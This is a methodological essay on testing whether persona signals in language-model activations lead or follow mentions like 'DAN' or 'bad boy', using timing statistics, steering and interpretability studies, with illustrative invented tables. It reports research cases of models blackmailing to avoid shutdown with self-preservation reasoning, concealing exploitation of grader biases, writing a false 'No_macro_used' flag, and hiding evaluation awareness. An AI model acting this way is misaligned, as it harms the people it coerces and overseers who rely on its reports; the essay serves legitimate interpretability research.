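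This preparation can start several words earlier. In "I'll play the bad boy here", the words "I'll play the" already suggest that some kind of character will follow. It is therefore worth measuring the signal both in the 20 tokens before the name and in a stricter window that ends before the sentence begins.

### Averaging the signal around mentions

The researcher keeps only the first adopted mention in each trace, because later ones follow text that already contains the name. For the same reason, the researcher should leave out traces whose prompt, including the system message, names the persona. Someone should also read the text before each remaining mention to check for descriptions of the persona that the labelling missed.

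Each mention then needs a control position. A good control is at a similar distance from the start of another trace, one that responds to the same prompt but never mentions the persona. It should also be at a similar point in a similar phrase, such as at "French" in "I'll answer in French", so that a latent for first-person plans can't produce a difference between the mention and the control.

The next step is to line up the traces on their mentions and average the signal at each distance *k*, where negative values of *k* are tokens before the mention. Neuroscientists call this an event-aligned average. With the controls subtracted, it is

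*D*(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*sᵢ*(*mᵢ* + *k*) − *s′ᵢ*(*cᵢ* + *k*)]

Here *sᵢ* is the signal in the trace with mention *i*, *s′ᵢ* is the signal in its control trace, *mᵢ* and *cᵢ* are the two positions, and *N* is the number of pairs. These values are invented:

| Tokens before the mention | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before mentions | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
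| Average before controls | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Difference *D* | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The onset is the earliest position from which *D* stays above a threshold until the mention. To set the threshold, the researcher can randomly swap the mention and control labels within pairs, recalculate *D* many times, and choose a value that only 5 percent of the resulting curves exceed at any position. If that value is 0.5, the onset in this example falls between 60 and 40 tokens before the mention, so the signal appears at least 40 tokens before the mention.

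The average can misrepresent individual traces, because a signal that jumps suddenly in every trace, but at a different distance from each mention, averages to a smooth rise. It therefore helps to estimate the onset in each trace as well and plot the distribution of onsets. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly sorted each occurrence of the word "wait" by whether it came before or after a jump in the probability of the answer.

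The set of traces being averaged may also change with distance from the mention. *The Value Axis* (2026) averaged a projection in 500-token bands along traces with and without backtracking (going back to revise earlier work). The group without backtracking shrank from 2,966 traces in the first band to 1,325 in the fifth because shorter traces had ended. When traces are aligned on mentions, the average also loses traces further back from the mention, since a mention at token 30 has no value 100 tokens earlier. The simplest remedy is to use only mentions with at least 100 trace tokens before them.

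### A worked example with 60 pairs

Suppose a study has 60 mentions, each from a different trace, and 60 matched controls. For each mention and control, the researcher classifies the signal as high if its average over the preceding 20 tokens exceeds a threshold set in advance.

| | High before control | Low before control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High before mention | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Low before mention | 6 | 21 | 27 |
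| Total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The signal is high before 55 percent of mentions and 20 percent of controls. Because the data are paired, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which *Correlation or Causation* (2025) used to compare models' answers before and after changes to their reasoning. It considers only the discordant pairs, where the mention and its control differ. There are 27 pairs in which only the mention has a high signal before it and 6 in which only the control does. If mentions and controls were alike, these 33 pairs should split about evenly. The statistic is

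(27 − 6)² / (27 + 6) = 441 / 33 ≈ 13.4

This is well above the usual threshold of 3.84, and an exact calculation gives a *p*-value of about 0.0003. The 35-percentage-point difference has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 52 points. These figures assume independent pairs.

The result would show that the signal tends to rise before mentions, but 27 of the 60 mentions had no high signal before them. If the signal were high before only 14 mentions in the stricter window, which ends at the previous sentence, most of the apparent lead would have come from the words leading up to the name.

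### Earlier text as an explanation

A signal that precedes the name may still be a response to something the model has already written. If a trace contains "I'll tell her the brakes are fine and let her find out" and then "bad boy it is", the villain latent could be activating in response to the first sentence, which already shows the character without naming it.

Research on the brain has a similar problem. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) found that brain activity just before a listener hears a word seemed to reflect words the listener had already heard. Some neuroscientists had interpreted this activity as a prediction of the coming word. In recordings of people listening to stories, information about future words improved a model of the brain activity only after listeners had heard those words, whereas information about past words kept improving it after they had ended.

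To test whether the persona signal helps predict mentions in a trace, the researcher can compare a classifier that uses the signal with one that uses only the preceding text. A text baseline can be hard to beat. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a language model's activations to try to decode the continuation of a path the model had not chosen. The probe's accuracy on matched pairs was 2.0 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice.

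### Cross-correlation and Granger tests

Cross-correlation uses the whole series, whereas event-aligned averages use one mention per trace. It correlates mentions at time *t* with the signal at *t* + *k* for many lags *k*. A peak at *k* = −30 would suggest that the signal leads by about 30 tokens. But persona signals often change slowly, which spreads the peak over many lags. Shift tests or swapped traces are still needed to estimate the correlation expected by chance.

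A Granger test asks whether the past signal improves predictions of mentions beyond what past mentions already provide. With *M*(*t*) equal to 1 if a mention starts at token *t* and 0 otherwise, a suitable model is

log[*P*(*M*(*t*) = 1) / *P*(*M*(*t*) = 0)] = *α* + Σ *βⱼM*(*t* − *j*) + Σ *γⱼs*(*t* − *j*)

Both sums run over a fixed number of earlier tokens. If including the *γ* terms improves predictions on new traces, the signal "Granger-causes" mentions. A second model with the roles reversed tests whether past mentions help predict the signal. Both models are useful because each series may help predict the other.

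Language models pose an unusual difficulty for this test because the text so far determines the activations. Past activations can therefore improve predictions only if the list of past mentions leaves out useful information from that text. If the comparison also recorded violent language, for example, the improvement might disappear. A positive Granger test thus depends heavily on which features of the text the comparison includes.

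Neither method can rule out a common cause, such as a hint in the prompt. If the hint raises the villain signal at the first token of the trace and separately leads the model to write "bad boy" at token 150, the signal predicts the mention 149 tokens ahead, even if removing the signal wouldn't change the mention. An early sentence in the trace can also cause both, so this problem remains even when all the traces come from one prompt. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) cites Judea Pearl's general form of this objection, which is that Granger causality is a kind of association and can't predict the effects of interventions.

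*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) used both kinds of evidence. It measured twelve internal units related to psychiatric symptoms while models answered the same 30 questions over 50 steps, and calculated how each unit's activation was associated with the others' activations one step later. In separate runs, it changed one unit during the first 25 steps and measured how the others changed. A persona study could similarly use lagged correlations to choose which interventions to try.

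### How far ahead models represent what they will write

The clearest evidence of planning comes from rhyming. A 2025 finding was that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to plan a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) followed this up by giving open-weight models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and training probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest models from three families, the activation at the line break contained information about that word, which came on average eight tokens later.

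They then tested whether the models used this information. They used activation patching, replacing the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, but they switched readily when the researchers patched the last word of the first line instead. All three models had represented the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma relied on that representation. A persona signal could also appear well before a mention without contributing to it.

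Planned words can also affect the words before them. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found features for an upcoming word such as "accountant" that made models write "an" instead of "a", and removing the features changed the output. But even large models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. These experiments cover distances of about a phrase or a line, so they give little reason to expect a persona signal hundreds of tokens before a name.

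A model's decision can appear in its activations much earlier than in its text. In the tool-use study by Esakkiraja and colleagues, probes on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUROC fell about 5 percent of the way through the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The first and last predictions agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

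*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that could act or abstain. Its probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the trace, about the same as a text-only baseline at 0.63, then reached 0.976 at the end. *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at the end may be reading information copied from the written explanation. Decisions can therefore form early or late depending on the model and task, so a persona study should measure onset separately for each persona and kind of prompt.

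Backtracking is closer to a persona mention because it is also an event within the trace. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) built directions for backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using tokens at various distances from the event. The direction that worked best for making the model backtrack came from 13 to 8 tokens before the event, and it worked better than one from the event itself. Similarly, a direction built from the text before persona mentions might influence them more than one built from the mentions themselves.

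### Changing the words

To test whether a mention sustains the persona signal, the researcher can replace it with a neutral sentence, such as "Short answer it is, then" for "Bad boy it is, then". The researcher can then keep the rest of the trace and run it through the model again, which shows how the mention affects the signal when the later words stay the same. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model write a new continuation, which shows how the mention affects both the later text and the signal.

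Suppose that over the 100 tokens after a mention, the signal averages 3.0 in new continuations of the original trace, 2.8 in continuations after the replacement, and 1.1 in matched controls. The mention then accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.9-point increase over matched controls, so most of the persona's activity would have continued without the name.

New continuations differ by chance, so each version of a trace needs many samples. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) removed one sentence of a trace at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and had a language model rate the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to 10. The paper treated ratings of 2 or below as evidence that the removed sentence influenced the later one, and ratings of 8 or above as evidence that it did not. A persona study should also have the model rewrite the later sentence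 without removing anything, to see how often it changes anyway.

A mention deleted from a reasoning trace may come back when the model continues from that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured this tendency, which they call resilience, by repeatedly resampling a trace until a sentence's content no longer reappeared. They studied four reasoning models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, with 20 traces per model and 100 continuations from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on how often the models used blackmail, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

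These self-preservation sentences resemble adopted mentions, since both describe the kind of agent the model takes itself to be. The result suggests that such statements can have little influence on behaviour. It doesn't show whether they reflect an internal state, because Macar and colleagues did not measure a persona signal. Deleted mentions that kept returning while the signal stayed high would be better evidence that something other than the words was sustaining the persona.

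*Thought Anchors* (2025) identifies a related problem. When a model rewrites certain types of sentence, such as expressions of uncertainty, it usually produces another sentence of the same type. A comparison with all the rewritten versions therefore includes many that still contain the content they were meant to remove. For persona mentions, the researcher should separately analyse continuations without any equivalent description, although these may differ from the others in more than the missing mention.

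The edit must also leave intact any text that states the decision. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the final reasoning step, which contained the answer, reduced a small model's accuracy on commonsense questions from 82 to 29 percent. Corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect. If a researcher deletes "I'll be the bad boy and tell her the brakes are fine", a change in the answer could come entirely from losing the second half of the sentence, which states the decision.

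The reverse experiment inserts a mention into a neutral trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) offers a useful design. It placed hints in the reasoning of three models and generated 100 responses to each of 50 queries with and without each hint. A persona version could compare "I'll answer as DAN" with "I should not answer as DAN" and "I'll answer in French". Researchers should measure the signal after the inserted sentence, for long enough to see whether it lasts. A rise that fades within a few words is probably a response to the words themselves, whereas one that lasts for hundreds of tokens and changes the answer suggests that the inserted sentence helped establish the persona.

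Handwritten insertions can miss real effects. Macar and colleagues compared them with sentences the model produced when resampled at the same point. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail and sentences taken from other traces changed the outcome only slightly. Resampled sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model often ignored or overwrote text that didn't fit the trace. If persona-feature activations didn't change after a handwritten "I'll answer as DAN", that would therefore be weak evidence that mentions have no effect.

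Random sampling provides a more natural experiment. Suppose a trace reaches "I'll play the", and the model gives "bad" a probability of 15 percent and "expert" 30 percent. The researcher can generate 100 continuations from each word. Both sets have the same activations up to "the", and the model could plausibly have written either word. Any average difference in the signal 100 tokens later, beyond sampling noise, must come from the chosen word and the text that followed it. This comparison can't show whether the persona was active before the chosen word, because the earlier signal is identical in both sets.

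### Changing the activations

Steering tests the other direction, from activation to mention, which neither Herrmann and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured when they steered their models.

A researcher can cut each trace 60 tokens before its first mention of the persona, suppress the persona direction for the next 40 tokens, then stop steering and count how often the model mentions the persona in the following 200 tokens. Stopping 20 tokens before the original mention makes it less likely that the intervention just blocks the name itself. The comparison needs continuations without steering, because many of them will also lack the mention by chance. The opposite experiment is to add the direction in traces that never mentioned the persona.

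Cutting the traces this way also reduces the number of samples the study needs. If mentions occur in 5 percent of ordinary traces and suppression halves that rate, the study needs about 900 traces per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If 40 percent of unsteered continuations from the cut traces mention the persona, about 80 continuations per condition give the same chance of detecting a fall to 20 percent. These figures assume independent traces.

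Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had this problem of rare statements when they studied whether models say they are being tested, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. A judge scored each response from 0 for no such statement to 3 for a change of strategy, and at least 93.9 percent of responses from every model scored 0. Steering toward the evaluation direction raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Steering away from it didn't consistently reduce the scores, which were already close to zero.

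Without steering, the direction barely predicted which prompts would produce these statements. The correlations were below 0.19 for all six models, and for four of them the direction did no better than random directions. This may be partly because so few responses contained a statement. But at full strength, the added steering vector was as long as the average activation, and Qwen3 32B sometimes returned an empty response. Steering this strong can make a model write something even if the same direction doesn't normally cause it to.

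The event-aligned average gives a more realistic strength. Twenty tokens before a mention, the signal in the invented table was 1.7 points higher than in controls. Adding or subtracting about 1.7 points along the persona direction would test whether a change of the usual size has an effect.

Random directions of the same length are needed as a control because almost any disturbance might change what a model writes. Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise made their model write "Wait" noticeably more often, although the backtracking direction had a much larger effect. They also compared the backtracking direction with directions for other parts of reasoning, such as deduction. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with an unrelated true-or-false direction, which changed none of the tool decisions. A persona study could use a pirate direction as its unrelated direction. If it increased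 mentions of DAN as much as the villain direction did, the effect would not be specific to villains.

A direction may also work by directly raising the token scores for the character's name. Ward and colleagues checked for a similar effect by multiplying their direction by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. The direction did not directly favour "wait" or "but", so its effect on backtracking had to pass through later processing. The same calculation for a villain direction should include every common name for the character.

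A study can measure how steering affects persona mentions without counting them in generated text. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) steered at a single token, at the end of a sentence proposing an answer, and measured the probability that the next word would begin backtracking. This gives a precise value from one run of the network. A persona study could measure the probability of "DAN" after "I'll answer as", though this would test only the choice of name, not whether the model would have begun such a sentence.

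Cheng and colleagues also found that the effect of steering depends on how researchers build the direction. They built one direction from the confidence that models reported and a second from the difference between final and earlier answer proposals. In Olmo 3 32B, switching from negative to positive steering changed the probability of backtracking by about 0.59 with the first direction and 0.56 with the second. But it changed reported confidence by 4.7 points on a 0-to-9 scale with the first and 1.1 points with the second. A direction built from the text just before persona mentions might similarly produce more mentions without making the model behave like the character, which is another reason to measure behaviour too.

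### Interpreting the results together

The interventions are most informative in combination with timing:

| Timing | Changing the words | Changing the activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal rises well before the mention | Removing the mention leaves the signal high | Suppression reduces mentions more than controls do | The mention reflects a persona that is already active |
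| Signal rises only after the mention | Adding a mention raises the signal for a long time | Earlier suppression has no specific effect | The words help to establish the persona |
| Signal rises before the mention and again after it | Removing the mention lowers the signal partway | Suppression reduces mentions | Each strengthens the other |
| Signal rises before the mention | Removing the mention changes little | Suppression has no specific effect | The prompt or earlier text causes both, or the direction is incomplete |
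| Signal rises on the name and soon fades | Rejected and adopted mentions have the same effect | Suppression has no specific effect | The signal tracks vocabulary |

The fourth pattern is the hardest to interpret. Ward and colleagues found that their model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive and sometimes didn't when it was active. They suspect that the direction is one of several that contribute to backtracking. If several directions also contribute to a villain persona, suppressing one might have little effect on mentions because the others compensate. Suppressing a group of tested persona latents together, with equally large groups of unrelated latents as controls, would help distinguish this compensation from a common cause.

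## Mentions without activation and activation without mentions

Even when mentions and the persona signal are clearly related overall, they will not match in many individual sentences. In the invented study of 500 traces, the villain signal was low in 120 of the 200 sentences that mentioned the villain, and 920 of the 1,000 high-signal sentences did not mention the villain. Either mismatch can come from the model, the labels or the measurement. A researcher can often find the cause by examining a sample of mismatched sentences, starting with the causes that are easiest to check.

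### The persona is named but the signal is low

When a mention appears without activation, it makes sense to check the label first. If the judge marked a quotation as an adopted mention, we would expect low activation, and there is no mismatch to explain. Someone who can't see the activations should reread each sampled sentence along with the text around it.

Rejected mentions are harder to interpret, because trying not to think about something can activate it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had Claude models copy a sentence while either thinking about a concept or ignoring it. They used a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Without either instruction, the concept almost never appeared on these lists. It appeared in many trials when the model was told to think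 about it, and in some, though fewer, when told to ignore it. "I should not answer as DAN" could similarly raise a DAN signal, so a high signal doesn't show that the model adopted the persona it mentioned.

If the label is correct, the low reading may be a measurement error. Researchers can check this by instructing the same model to adopt the persona in its traces on similar tasks, then measuring the signal in the sentences after the one that names the persona. If the signal is still low, the layer, latent or SAE is unsuitable, and the original low reading is uninformative.

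*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the layer can matter. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two copies of a model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to try to reconstruct the activation from that description. The researchers applied NLAs to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit supposed biases in the model that graded it, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so.

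An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the grader's biases as a general idea, but one for a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned only individual biases. An SAE at the earlier layer had a latent for one bias, chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea. An SAE for a reasoning model could likewise have latents for insults and lies but none for a villain.

The same study measured a case of mentions without activation. In a simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. The share of responses in which Opus 4.6 wrote that it was being tested was larger than the share in which the NLA descriptions indicated this. Sampling explains part of the gap, since the researchers read only 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If the remark takes up 2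 percent of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 36 percent of the time. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens next to the remark, and the researchers leave the reason to future work.

The persona may also be represented somewhere other than the tokens the researcher measured. Attention lets a model fetch information from earlier positions, as Beckmann and Butlin describe, so it may not need to keep a persona active throughout the trace. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of eight animals followed by colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals from the word lists. A few lines of algebra might displace a villain persona in the same way, even if the model retrieves it later to write the answer.

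Writing something down may also reduce the need to represent it. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word directions at every token while a model solved school mathematics problems. This did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. If personas work like this, the signal could fall after a mention because the mention stores the persona.

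To test whether the persona is stored elsewhere, the researcher can suppress the persona direction at earlier positions and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the persona was influencing the model despite the low activation at the mention.

If none of this explains the mismatch, the persona words may be only a learned habit of style. In that case, the same stock phrase should appear across unrelated prompts, and replacing it with a neutral sentence should change neither the later signal nor the answer. The check with instructed personas should also have shown that the signal rises when the model is told to adopt a persona.

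However, a model that learns to say a phrase can also come to represent it internally. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested how honestly it reported software bugs, without asking for any reflection. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, although it never wrote a reflection. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. Training the model to say something in one situation had therefore changed its activations and behaviour in situations where it didn't say it. A phrase like "bad boy persona" could start as a habit and later affect a model's activations and behaviour in the same way.

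### The signal is high but no persona is named

When a persona feature activates without a mention, the simplest explanation is that the mention was missed because it was worded indirectly, such as "the version of me without rules". A reader should check the whole paragraph around each sampled sentence, since the description may come slightly before or after the high activation.

The threshold may also be too low. If 1 percent of sentences in neutral traces exceed it, about 200 of the 20,000 sentences should exceed it even if the villain is never active. Raising the threshold helps separate this background from a real excess. If only 0.1 percent of neutral sentences exceeded it, the researcher would expect about 20 high readings, so 300 would need another explanation.

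A context latent may be responding to the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. Their method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the word "fictional" could rank highly during a normal discussion of novels. The two-by-two test includes violent passages without a villain, which can show whether a villain latent is responding to violence.

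A persona signal may also describe someone other than the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker, and Anthropic later found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. A "Russian speaker" signal here would describe the user, not a character the model was playing. The word lists of Gurnee and colleagues have the same weakness. They show which concepts are present but not how they relate, so "villain" could refer to the model, the user or a character in a story.

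To find out whose trait a signal reflects, the researcher can change who has the trait. One version of the prompt might have a cruel user and a polite assistant, and another might swap these traits. A signal that is equally high in both versions doesn't distinguish the user's cruelty from the assistant's.

If these explanations fail, the model may be portraying the persona without naming it. Sometimes a reader can see this, as in "I'll tell her the brakes are fine and let her find out." In other cases the text looks ordinary, and only the feature's activation suggests a persona.

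### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a reader goes through 100 sentences drawn at random from the 920 with a high signal and no labelled mention. These results are invented:

| What the reader finds | Sentences in the sample | Estimate for all 920 |
|---|---|---|
| A mention that the labels missed | 6 | 55 |
| A dark topic with no villain | 34 | 313 |
| A hostile user or fictional figure | 22 | 202 |
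| The model portraying a villain without naming him | 11 | 101 |
| Ordinary text | 27 | 248 |

Before the audit, mentions accounted for only 80 of 1,000 high-signal sentences, or 8 percent. If all 80 are genuine, the villain is recognisably present in an estimated 80 + 55 + 101 = 236 high-signal sentences. He is named in 135 of them, or 57 percent, and portrayed without being named in the other 101. These estimates are rough, because the 11 unnamed portrayals in the sample are compatible with about 55 to 175 in the full set.

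The 248 sentences of ordinary text are close to the 200 that a 1 percent threshold would produce by chance. But a persona that leaves no sign in the text would also be counted in this row, because a reader can't distinguish it from a chance activation.

Often an audit finds no cases at all. If the true share of missed mentions is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding none:

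*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 samples, the exact limit is 2.95 percent and the rule gives 3 percent. The rule is less accurate for 10 samples, giving 30 percent instead of 26.

Ruling out missed mentions takes many checks when they are rare. Under the rule, if a reader checks 150 of the 19,800 sentences without a labelled mention and finds no missed mentions, up to 2 percent could still contain one. That is 396 missed mentions, almost twice the 200 the study found. Lowering the limit to 20 would take about 3,000 checks. If the question is only whether high-signal sentences lack mentions, checking just those sentences is more efficient. Finding no missed mentions in 100 of them would limit the number missed among all 920 to about 28.

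Related samples provide less evidence than independent ones. In another version of the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 responses, which gives an upper limit of 1.7 percent on the blackmail rate. But the responses came from six prompts, with 30 for each. If responses to the same prompt always agreed, there would effectively be six samples, and the limit for similar prompts would be 39 percent. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. When the researchers suppressed the model's recognition that the scenario was artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses.

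### Influences that models leave unsaid

Researchers have observed other unspoken influences on models, which makes it more plausible that a persona could shape behaviour without appearing in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and included a line of code in the system prompt that promised a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number. This comparison shows that the reward influenced the answer, and it doesn't rely on interpreting activations.

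NLA descriptions did mention the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say "penalty" instead of "reward", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token of the system prompt. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. The result is good evidence that an unspoken representation affected the answer, although the behaviour was sensitive to details of the prompt. A model also has less reason to explain itself when asked for a number than when writing a long reasoning trace.

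In a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the evidence is less direct. The model was supposed to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The false statement is visible in the code, but the claim that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader comes from NLA descriptions, which sometimes contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes in these descriptions were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Persona readings should likewise be given more weight when they are general or recur at nearby tokens.

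The best numbers on what models recognize but don't write come from studying evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared what Opus 4.6 wrote with NLA descriptions on 16 evaluations. They counted a response as internally aware if any of the 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test. On 10 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses were internally aware, and on 7 of those the model never said that it was being tested. Only in the blackmail scenario did the model say so in more than 5 percent of responses.

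Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that NLAs detected unspoken awareness 16 percent of the time in a test of destructive actions while coding. They detected awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1 percent of real conversations on Claude.ai.

The 5 percent cut-off is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 50 coding sessions, a rate of 4 percent with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Rates slightly above 5 percent in the evaluations could therefore reflect measurement error, though rates of 16 and 26 percent are harder to explain that way. The rate is also sensitive to rare errors, because a false alarm on any one of the 50 descriptions is enough to flag a response. If each description had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors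 were independent, about 5 percent of responses would be flagged.

The measure has some support beyond the raw rates, because detected awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations whose prompts the researchers rewrote to look more like real use. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. Similarly, a persona signal that is high in 20 percent of sentences doesn't mean that the model is in character 20 percent of the time.

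### What a model is able to say

A persona could also go unmentioned because its representation is not in a form that the model can readily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a "Jacobian lens", the method behind their word lists. It estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the output at the same token and at later ones:

*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*a*(*t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

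Here *a*(*t*) is the activation at the chosen layer, and *f*(*t*′) is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Apart from a normalising step, multiplying *J a*(*t*) by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores ranks the whole vocabulary. Because of the averaging, the top words are those the model is generally ready to write if an occasion arises, even if it isn't about to write them.

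The researchers then built vectors for ordinary concepts from differences between average activations. They split each vector into a part made from at most 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. But when a model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, swapping one concept's word part for another's put the new concept among the top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5 percent.

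If persona vectors are similar, most of an ordinary persona signal comes from the part that has little effect on what the model reports, so the signal could be high even when the model has little tendency to name the persona. A researcher can test this by splitting a villain vector in the same way and tracking the two parts separately. If the explanation is right, adopted mentions should follow the word part more closely, and many silent activations should be strong only in the remainder.

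Some tasks don't seem to require a representation of the relevant word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model might similarly maintain a sarcastic tone without using any representation of the word "sarcastic". Activation without a mention would then be normal and wouldn't imply the model was concealing anything.

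Other representations are available to report but go unmentioned because nothing calls for them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can sometimes notice and name a concept that researchers insert into their activations. Gurnee and colleagues later inserted "lightning" while a model was reading the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported what it had detected, but the word didn't appear earlier in its reply.

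This suggests interrupting a trace when the villain signal is high and asking the model which character it is playing. The answer would be useful but not decisive because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a follow-up question lets a model draw new conclusions from the whole text, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly. Asking the same question at matched points where the signal is low would show how often the model gives the same answer anyway.

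The most direct result on personas comes from role-play. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet, and also gave it 12 conversations in which the assistant drifted out of character. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in both settings, but not when the model was in its default persona. "Disclaimer" appeared in none of the conversations. The version without post-training didn't show this pattern.

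Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to represent that it is playing a role without mentioning it. However, these words don't identify the role, and they may reflect the Assistant's view of the performance rather than the character. That would fit Danilov and colleagues' finding that Gemma keeps a core of the Assistant while playing someone else. The measurement also comes from one fixed token per turn, so it can't show how a persona develops during a trace.

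In another experiment, the researchers began the model's answer with an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then ranked highly, although the model argued for the imposed choice in 88 percent of cases. An internal objection can apparently occur without any sign of it in the text.

If the lens finds no persona, that is only weak evidence that none is active. The lens finds only concepts with a single-token name, so "bad boy persona" would appear in pieces, if at all. Some of its word lists are unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that well-practised behaviour may bypass these word directions, and this could include a persona that training has heavily reinforced.

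### Hidden persona or imprecise instrument

If the villain signal is high throughout a passage of ordinary arithmetic, the model may be in character without showing it in the text, or the direction may partly track something other than the persona. Herrmann and colleagues left both possibilities open for the explorer and analyst directions that stayed active without matching text.

The blackmail scenario offers the best support for taking an activation seriously when the reasoning trace doesn't mention it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 7 percent. The model's recognition that the scenario was a test was therefore affecting both what it wrote and what it did. Removing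 the same number of unrelated word directions would help show how specific the effect is. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most responses, so this recognition was only one influence on its behaviour.

Agreement between instruments is weaker support. Gurnee and colleagues turned their lens into a score for evaluation awareness by comparing "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 unrelated words. On Opus 4.6, the score distinguished positions that NLAs had flagged as aware from a sample of other positions with an AUROC of 0.85. But both methods read the same activations, and both could respond to talk about tests rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

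The two methods disagreed about the Russian replies. In one English message, NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the first obvious cue, the word "vodka", while the lens showed no specifically Russian words there. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This favours the NLA reading, so the lens probably missed something real here. In other cases NLAs have invented details, and someone who trusted them would believe something was there when it wasn't.

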